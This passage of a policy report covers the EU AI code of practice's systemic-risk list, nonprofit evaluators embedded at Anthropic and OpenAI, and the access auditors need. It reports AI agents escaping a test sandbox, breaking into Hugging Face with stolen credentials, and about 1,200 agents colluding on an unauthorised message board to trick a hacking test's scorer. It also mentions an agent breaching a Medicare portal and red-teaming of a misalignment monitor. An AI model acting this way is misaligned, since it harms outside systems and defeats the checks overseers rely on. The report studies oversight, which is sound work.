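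Sixteen organisations and individuals replied in a joint letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. On the first point, they answered that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material, so adopting the companies' priorities would repeat their omissions.

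Their answer to the second point was stronger. The CDT paper shows that a product can contain a risky model and still fall outside the Act's stricter rules for finished systems. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks covers only very large platforms and search engines. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that developers are often the only people who can examine a model's training data, and a small company that buys access to a finished model can't. Outside researchers found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a well-known collection of training pictures, only because it was open.

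The third point was more evenly balanced. The phrase about high-impact capabilities is in the law, and the chairs could not ignore it. But the AI Act's introductory text also names harmful bias, discrimination and privacy when it explains systemic risk, which would be odd if the definition excluded them. The CDT paper also cites research on African-American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but could show more prejudice against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities, and the chairs' test would include it.

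The signatories had allies in the European Parliament. In the same week, members who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission to express "grave concern" and called the reinterpretation of the law "dangerous, undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they feared the EU was giving in to American technology companies and the Trump administration. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* shows that the company also objected to the list of selected risks, as it had since the first draft.

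The final text was a compromise. The same four risks remain compulsory, but companies must now go through a set procedure for the others:

1. The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must draw on examples in the code, which include discrimination, privacy, child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
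2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use the model.
4. It analyses every risk that qualifies, including by testing the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer finds that its model recommends lower salaries for women than for men with the same experience. The developer has to put discrimination on its list. If it concludes that older, weaker models do the same, it can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop after the third step. Under the first two drafts, it would have had to treat the risk as systemic if the discrimination was illegal and large-scale.

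The final version of the code still singles out four risks and keeps the test based on high-impact capabilities, which civil society had objected to most. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, overstate the change when they describe this version as no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. The main gain is that a company must consider the other risks and document how it did so, which gives the AI Office a record to check.

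The chairs' view of the law appears unchanged. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the third step will often exclude discrimination.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

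Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the EU code of practice (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). By September 2025, Meta was the only one of the largest companies that had refused, according to Torchio and Goodger. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that mentions non-consensual intimate images. About six months after the final text came out, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing such images on X in huge numbers.

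The Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act. It could not yet have used its enforcement powers under the AI Act, because the rules for general-purpose models, which applied from 2 August 2025, were not yet enforceable. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Office can enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for models already on the market from August 2027. The office had also promised signatories a one-year grace period and more leniency on fines.

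Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model explaining how they assessed the risks. The public gets summaries, so a charity that wants to know why a company decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk may find only a short account of the reasoning given to the regulator. Torchio and Goodger object that even the AI Office receives the full report only when the model is released, which may be too late to prevent harm.

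Staffing is another constraint. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic risk rules, but warned hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the office can examine only a few reports closely, it will probably start with weapons and cyberattacks, where every company has the same clear duty.

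The code does give outsiders one firmer role, in testing models. Developers must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. These evaluators can come from nonprofits. The code mentions broader cooperation with civil society only in its introductory recitals, where signatories recognise its importance but promise nothing specific.

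### Influence or legitimacy

Critics of convening argue that the organiser gains legitimacy from everyone who attends, whether or not they influence the result. The EU's closing message to participants fits this criticism because it reported the numbers of stakeholders, meetings and responses, which measure attendance rather than influence. A participant could have responded to all three drafts without changing any of them.

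Defenders reply that participants learn what is planned while there is still time to object, and that the text improves as a result. Torchio and Goodger judge that the Commission, "for the most part, skilfully managed" an inclusive process, although it became less transparent towards the end. They thank experts from Pour Demain, which signed the joint letter, for contributing to their paper. They are therefore not distant observers, but this connection makes their fairly favourable verdict more telling. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) expects the code to be valuable for global governance. It also reports complaints that the pace and the technical knowledge required made it hard for some groups to take part.

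The history of the risk list supports the critics' view of early influence. Civil society groups had taken part in the working groups and in two rounds of comments, but the third draft still removed discrimination from the compulsory list.

Advance information helped participants less than it might seem, because the Commission published the drafts. A group outside the process could have read the third one and written the same objections. Participants did get to question the drafters at a workshop on 24 March. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one speaker there argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. If the account in Tech Policy Press is right, companies got the most useful early information, which was the late text before publication.

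The defenders have a stronger case about the quality of the text, although it depends on which draft the final version is compared with. The final version is better for civil society than the third draft on all the contested risks. Compared with the first draft, it is weaker on discrimination but stronger on abuse images, which the first draft left as an open question and the final version names as examples.

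Civil society groups can claim some of the credit for this recovery, but probably not most of it. The charities supplied detailed arguments, and the parliamentarians gave the Commission a political reason to listen. The parliamentarians had written the law the chairs were interpreting, so their public accusation that the code contradicted it was harder to dismiss than a letter from charities. One of them, Brando Benifei, later said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The two campaigns were also connected. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote an article against the third draft with two working group members, had worked for Benifei for ten years.

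Pressure in the other direction was also strong. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, notes that since the Act was adopted, EU policy had shifted towards cutting red tape and catching up with competitors. Without civil society groups in the process, the chairs might have kept the third draft's list or shortened it further. Nobody can show this, but the possibility is a fair reason for groups to keep attending even when they lose.

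The human rights group WITNESS, which had joined the March protest, called the final text "more balanced" than the earlier drafts but still thought it put private interests first (WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*). That seems about right for the risk list. Outsiders can make such a judgement because the Commission published each draft and the chairs explained many of their changes. PAI's papers have no comparable record, so a member that suspects it was included for show must rely mostly on its own experience, as Access Now did.

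A group can also leave. When Access Now resigned from PAI, the partnership lost a critic whose membership had made it more credible. But if a charity had left the EU process, the companies would have stayed and the code would still have taken effect. The next chance to change the list of risks is a review of the code, due by 2027.

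## Nonprofit evaluators with access inside AI companies

Under the EU code of practice, developers of the riskiest AI models normally have to let outsiders test those models. In 2026 some companies went further and let evaluators work in their offices. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside an AI company is close to an employee's. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced models can do and how well companies control them. METR is both a civil society organisation and an assurance provider, because donors fund it and companies give it access so that it can report its conclusions to the public.

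### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when they escaped from the test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. For the investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

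The transcripts let the investigators study the agents' motives, which Hugging Face could not have learned from its own servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood contractor, reports that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

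### What METR could not check

OpenAI and METR had agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach had spread, or whether the planned repairs would be enough. Almost all of its data came from 7 to 13 July, but according to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July.

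The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the agents had written but couldn't test what the model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

To read 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have to read about 72 a day. The team relied heavily on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case, an AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR had AI review the same behaviour again, and the second analysis suggested that the first might have exaggerated how worrying the behaviour was.

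METR disclosed these limits, and OpenAI let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate. The report is good evidence of why the agents acted as they did that week, but it gives almost no information about whether OpenAI could prevent another attack.

### The September letter

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who led the audits of face analysis software. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

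1. *Independence.* Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on their findings.
2. *Variety.* Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. *Transparency.* Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
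4. *Protection from retaliation.* Evaluators don't risk a retaliatory lawsuit or the loss of their funding for reaching unflattering conclusions.
5. *Access.* Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

Several signatories work for organisations that would benefit if companies let in more evaluators. However, the first condition would also cost some of these organisations money, because it bars evaluators from doing other significant business with the companies they assess.

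### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which gives each of four assessors a separate task:

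- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will assess whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
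- Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

The table compares both sets of terms with the letter's conditions.

| Condition | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Variety | METR has the deepest access; others, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less | Four assessors with different tasks |
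| Transparency | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can reveal that it did so | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays; assessors can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |
| Protection from retaliation | Access depends on Anthropic's consent | Access depends on OpenAI's consent; Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee |
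| Access | "Employee-like" for METR's six staff | Limited to what each agreed task requires |

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to the letter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

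Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but OpenAI does not let it publish any results about such models. This restriction removes much of the public benefit of inside access, because the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. The safety committee will receive the full findings, which has some value because the committee can stop a release.

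OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that one of the company's public claims is false.

Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing secrets. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes two security incidents at METR. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's online systems in the other. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

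### METR's first results from Anthropic

METR used its new access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Outsiders have little hope of measuring this. The speedup matters because models' capabilities could advance faster than safety work.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

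On the same day, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of that risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had greatly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested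 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but it conveyed more confidence than the company had. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report. This case is the clearest example so far of an embedded evaluator correcting the impression a company's own account gave.

Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's conclusions about the pace of research. Even specialists cannot check most of the best evidence, whereas anyone who doubted the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of sexualised Grok images could at least redo its arithmetic. METR's competence and independence therefore matter more than a campaign group's would.

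### What standard embedded evaluators use

METR's review judged Anthropic by the company's own threshold and by whether the evidence supported the company's claims. Apollo will take a similar approach at OpenAI, testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

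This is close to an audit, because each claim gives the assessor something definite to confirm or reject. But auditors also need reliable ways of measuring. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's tests only because it learned in training to game them. For now, an embedded evaluator's report on this kind of risk is an expert opinion that depends heavily on judgement. Redacting evidence is therefore more harmful, since other experts might interpret it differently.

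### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also need to talk to staff, who may know about failed tests or concerns that were never written down. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published a letter disputing this a week later.

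*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify the information or the policies. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

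Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI needs to be able to enforce confidentiality, since no company would let evaluators in if its staff could pass on anything they liked. But whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because anyone who doesn't know exactly what the three were dismissed for has good reason to say as little as possible. The letter said that the company's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

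OpenAI's November terms give the company some control over what evaluators can publish from conversations with its employees. Apollo can use information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing one person's mistake as fact. But if Apollo has no other evidence for an employee's criticism, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

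The September letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask for the same protection for employees who speak to the evaluators.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR's standard policy is not to take payment from a company for assessments like the one in August. That month, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably withstand losing any one company's cooperation. OpenAI did supply about $400,000 of AI usage, at list prices, for the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce similarly accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace.

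It is less clear what Apollo and Goodfire receive. Apollo has its own monitoring product, Watcher, and selling it to OpenAI at significant scale would conflict with the letter's first condition. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement is closer to a second-party assessment than to an independent one.

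Evaluators that refuse fees can still have personal ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is joining the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Few people have the skills for this work and many of them know each other, so some ties are hard to avoid. These ties are a reason to have several evaluators examine the same question, which neither company has clearly promised to do.

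### Access that the company can withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, an AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's access. An evaluator that expects this may soften its criticism without anyone noticing.

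METR's published work is fairly good evidence that it has not seriously softened its criticism. After reviewing part of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much greater access five months later. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again in November, though it still concluded that the risk was low. A harder test would be having to report that a company's most valuable model was too dangerous to use, especially if the company disagreed.

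The main argument for accepting these weaknesses is that outsiders cannot test some of the most important claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose during development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

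In its complaint about OpenAI's safeguards, The Midas Project could establish from published documents what OpenAI said about its internal monitoring, but not how well the monitoring worked. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents, and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, also with some success. These exercises are probably the most useful product of inside access so far, because a company can act on a specific weakness even if the public never learns the details.

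The argument supports inside access only on some terms. An evaluator that can see little and publish even less of it may do harm by lending its name to a company's claims. Apollo itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Evaluators therefore need the right to disclose the restrictions placed on them. If METR had not been able to reveal how much evidence Anthropic redacted, readers would have relied on its report more than they should have.

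Evaluators also cannot make a company fix what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who signed the September letter, says that outside testing has to come with other measures, including an obligation to correct deficiencies. Rubio-Licht also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Under such a law, a company could no longer end all inspection by withdrawing its consent, but if it could still choose its evaluators, it could replace a critical one with someone more agreeable.

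## How civil society compares with regulators and assurance providers

An evaluator working inside an AI company sees far more of it than a campaign group does, but only a regulator can fine the company, and it must first build a legal case. The table compares civil society groups, assurance providers and regulators, using examples so far. Nonprofits that work inside companies, such as METR, are counted here as assurance providers.

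| | Civil society group with outside access | Assurance provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Released products, public documents and court filings | Whatever the company agrees to share, from a few days of testing to employee-like access | Records and testimony it can demand by law, though companies may resist |
| Standard applied | The law, the company's promises or the group's own criteria | Questions agreed with the company, often based on the company's own thresholds | Legislation, which may leave the details to the company |
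| Power to compel | None, except through a lawsuit | None beyond its contract | Subpoenas, information requests and orders to keep records |
| Consequence of a bad finding | Bad publicity, and more only if somebody else acts | The company may fix the fault or end the arrangement | Fines, lawsuits or binding conditions |
| Speed | Days to months | Days to weeks, once the company has agreed terms | Months to years |
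| Publication | Whatever the group chooses | Whatever the terms allow, often with redactions | Decisions and court filings, while much of the evidence stays confidential |
| Liability for error | Lawsuits from the company and lost credibility | Claims under its contract and lost credibility | A court can overturn the decision |

AI Forensics published its analysis of Grok four days after the last images in its sample, while the European Commission still had no decision on Grok after ten months. METR reported on the Hugging Face break-in after about six weeks, and California took about four months to sue OpenAI over it.

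Liability discourages false accusations more than false reassurance. A group that criticises a company may face a lawsuit even if it is right, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did. An evaluator that wrongly reassures the public runs less risk, because the company has no reason to complain and people who are harmed may never trace the harm to the report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established good practice. Without that condition, the protection would make careless reassurance even less risky for evaluators.

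### Checking a claim about loss of control

Suppose a developer says it assessed the risk of losing control of its new model before release. To check this claim properly, an overseer would have to establish five things.

| What needs checking | Watchdog with outside access | Hired auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment took place | Only if the company published it | Yes, if the company hands over the file | Yes, by demanding the file |
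| It finished before the release | Rarely | Usually, from dated records | Yes, from records and staff testimony |
| It covered the version on sale | Rarely | Yes, by testing both versions | Only with technical help |
| The tests could have revealed the danger | Partly, from published methods | Better than the other two, though the methods are immature | Only with technical help |
| The company acted on the results | Only if it made a visible change | Only if the agreed scope covers such decisions | Yes, from internal messages |

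A watchdog would compare a company's safety framework with its system card, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. Within about a day, it could show that the card lacked an assessment the company had promised, but it couldn't show why the assessment was missing.

A hired auditor could read the assessment, repeat some of the tests and question the people who ran them. The auditor would miss any document the company held back and anything outside the agreed scope. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that METR's investigation at OpenAI covered only seven questions, all agreed in advance.

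A regulator could obtain emails showing that managers approved the release before the tests had finished, even if nobody had told the auditor. But it could also find that the company had complied with the law and still not know whether the tests were any good. This is a particular risk under a law such as California's SB 53, which lets companies write their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

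### How much access an audit needs

The auditor's advantage in this example comes from its access. Goyal and colleagues measured how much difference one kind of access makes by simulating audits in which they separately varied access to a system's internal values, the number of queries, and computing power. For each combination, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and tested it on cases it had not seen.

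They tested the probes on three tasks: estimating a fairness gap (the difference between a system's average predictions for two groups of people), detecting when a developer had secretly swapped the system's real answer for its answer to a different input, and telling whether a language model was lying.

For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

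| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries or transcripts | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per system | 100 to 3,000 per model |
| Effect of more internal access | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average score rises from about 0.50 to 0.69 | First internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less |
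| Effect of more data | Average error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries, but only with some internal access | Adds 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The fairness result is encouraging for groups with only outside access. A fairness gap is a fact about a system's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs enough of them. Suppose a system accepts about half the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor splits *n* queries equally between the groups. The standard error of the measured gap is then:

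√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*

The standard error is 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 1 point with 10,000, so the smaller test could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. A charity that wants to measure discrimination should therefore probably ask for more queries and the money to run them before asking to see inside the model.

Swapped answers are a much harder problem for outsiders. A probe that used only the final answers did no better than chance, however many it used. Outsiders' one defence is anonymity, because a company can doctor an auditor's results only if it knows who the auditor is. The adults who posed as children on Character.AI were hard to spot, but an invited auditor with a special account is easy to identify.

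When detecting lies, more data can make up for some of the missing access to a model's internals. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of probes trained on 100 transcripts with one internal layer. Probes with both the larger dataset and the layer scored 0.98. But the transcripts were already labelled as honest or deceptive, and researchers had told the models when to lie. An outside group would have trouble getting such labels for a commercial model.

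Even with full internal access and the most training data, the probes averaged only 0.67 on new kinds of lie, compared with 0.99 on the kind they were trained on. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, scores for two of the models were close to chance. More training data often made performance on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted too closely to one kind. A model escaping human control might well deceive people in ways nobody had labelled in advance, so these probes would be weak evidence for the loss-of-control claim.

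The study is limited because two of its three tasks used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and better probes might get more out of the same resources. It also left out company records and staff interviews, which the auditor relied on for much of the loss-of-control example, so it provides little evidence about the value of METR having desks at Anthropic.

### Professional auditors with deep access

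People who agree that somebody should look inside AI companies disagree about who should do it. Brundage and colleagues want independent professionals, from businesses or nonprofits, to verify what frontier developers say about safety and security. They argue mainly that publishing more information cannot replace this verification, because some details have to stay secret and others take expertise to interpret. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its protection against theft and how its leaders make safety decisions. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the facts behind them changed, for example after a major model update.

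One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Level 2 is the proposal's near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risk across the whole organisation. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, such as hiding a failed loss-of-control test, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

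Brundage and colleagues suggest three ways to stop auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them: compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

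Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would gain work from this plan. The proposal is less self-serving than it might look, because these organisations would also have to submit to the new oversight body. Even this case for private auditors therefore relies on the state to oversee them.

### Public bodies for the most sensitive tests

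*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies carry out the most sensitive evaluations themselves. The paper examines nine inspection systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

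Advanced AI meets all four conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of governance and security, along with tests that need only a model's outputs, to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. They described who inspects each industry but did not measure whether the inspections worked, so their study supports the recommendation only indirectly.

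European law has moved towards this position since 2024. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the Commission's enforcement powers over new models began in August 2026. Australia may follow. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the government announced plans in November for a dedicated AI safety regulator and compulsory independent evaluations, after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027.

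In the United States, SB 53 relies mainly on companies' own tests, and Ziosi reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would bring in outside evaluators, but it is still a bill.

The political independence of American regulators has also weakened. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, gives the example of the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who joined a presidential task force that manages relations with the leading AI companies while his agency was investigating several of them. President Trump had threatened those companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development.

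Stein and colleagues list public bodies among the most independent auditors. That independence is now doubtful for a US agency whose findings might slow a technology the president wants to speed up. A public evaluator would be more credible if the law fixed its budget, protected its director and required it to publish its results.

### A legal right of access for civil society

Hartmann and colleagues want the law to give researchers, charities and journalists access to models and data, because outsiders look for harms that compliance checks may not cover. Their examples include discrimination by a system for detecting welfare fraud in Rotterdam. They also point out that companies that close off their data escape the scrutiny that more open competitors attract.

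The EU's Digital Services Act provides for more outside scrutiny than its AI Act does. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses its auditor but cannot keep the same one for more than ten consecutive years. If the audit recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or justify taking other measures. The Act also gives vetted researchers access to data. The AI Act has no comparable provision for researchers, and it lets the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products.

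This gap has narrowed only slightly since 2024. The detailed rules on platform data took effect in October 2025, so researchers can now apply for access, but they must belong to an organisation whose main purpose is research or teaching. That could include a research nonprofit but would exclude most campaign groups and newspapers. The AI Act still has no equivalent, and nonprofits can test models under its code of practice only if the developers choose them.

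Security is the most serious objection to wider access, because each organisation with access to a company's unreleased models is another target for thieves, and small charities rarely have strong defences. Access to data avoids much of this danger, although it raises questions about users' privacy. Data access may also be more useful, since Goyal and colleagues found that extra data improved fairness audits more than internal access did. A right to query released models in bulk, and to see anonymised samples of real use, would meet many of the needs Hartmann and colleagues describe without giving charities access to unreleased models.

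The three proposals are compatible because they suit different risks. Public evaluators are better for tests involving weapons or loss of control, at least where the government does not interfere with them. Private auditors are probably quicker at checking security and management. Charities and journalists are more likely to notice harms that neither the company nor the state was looking for.

### The industry's plan for its own standards body

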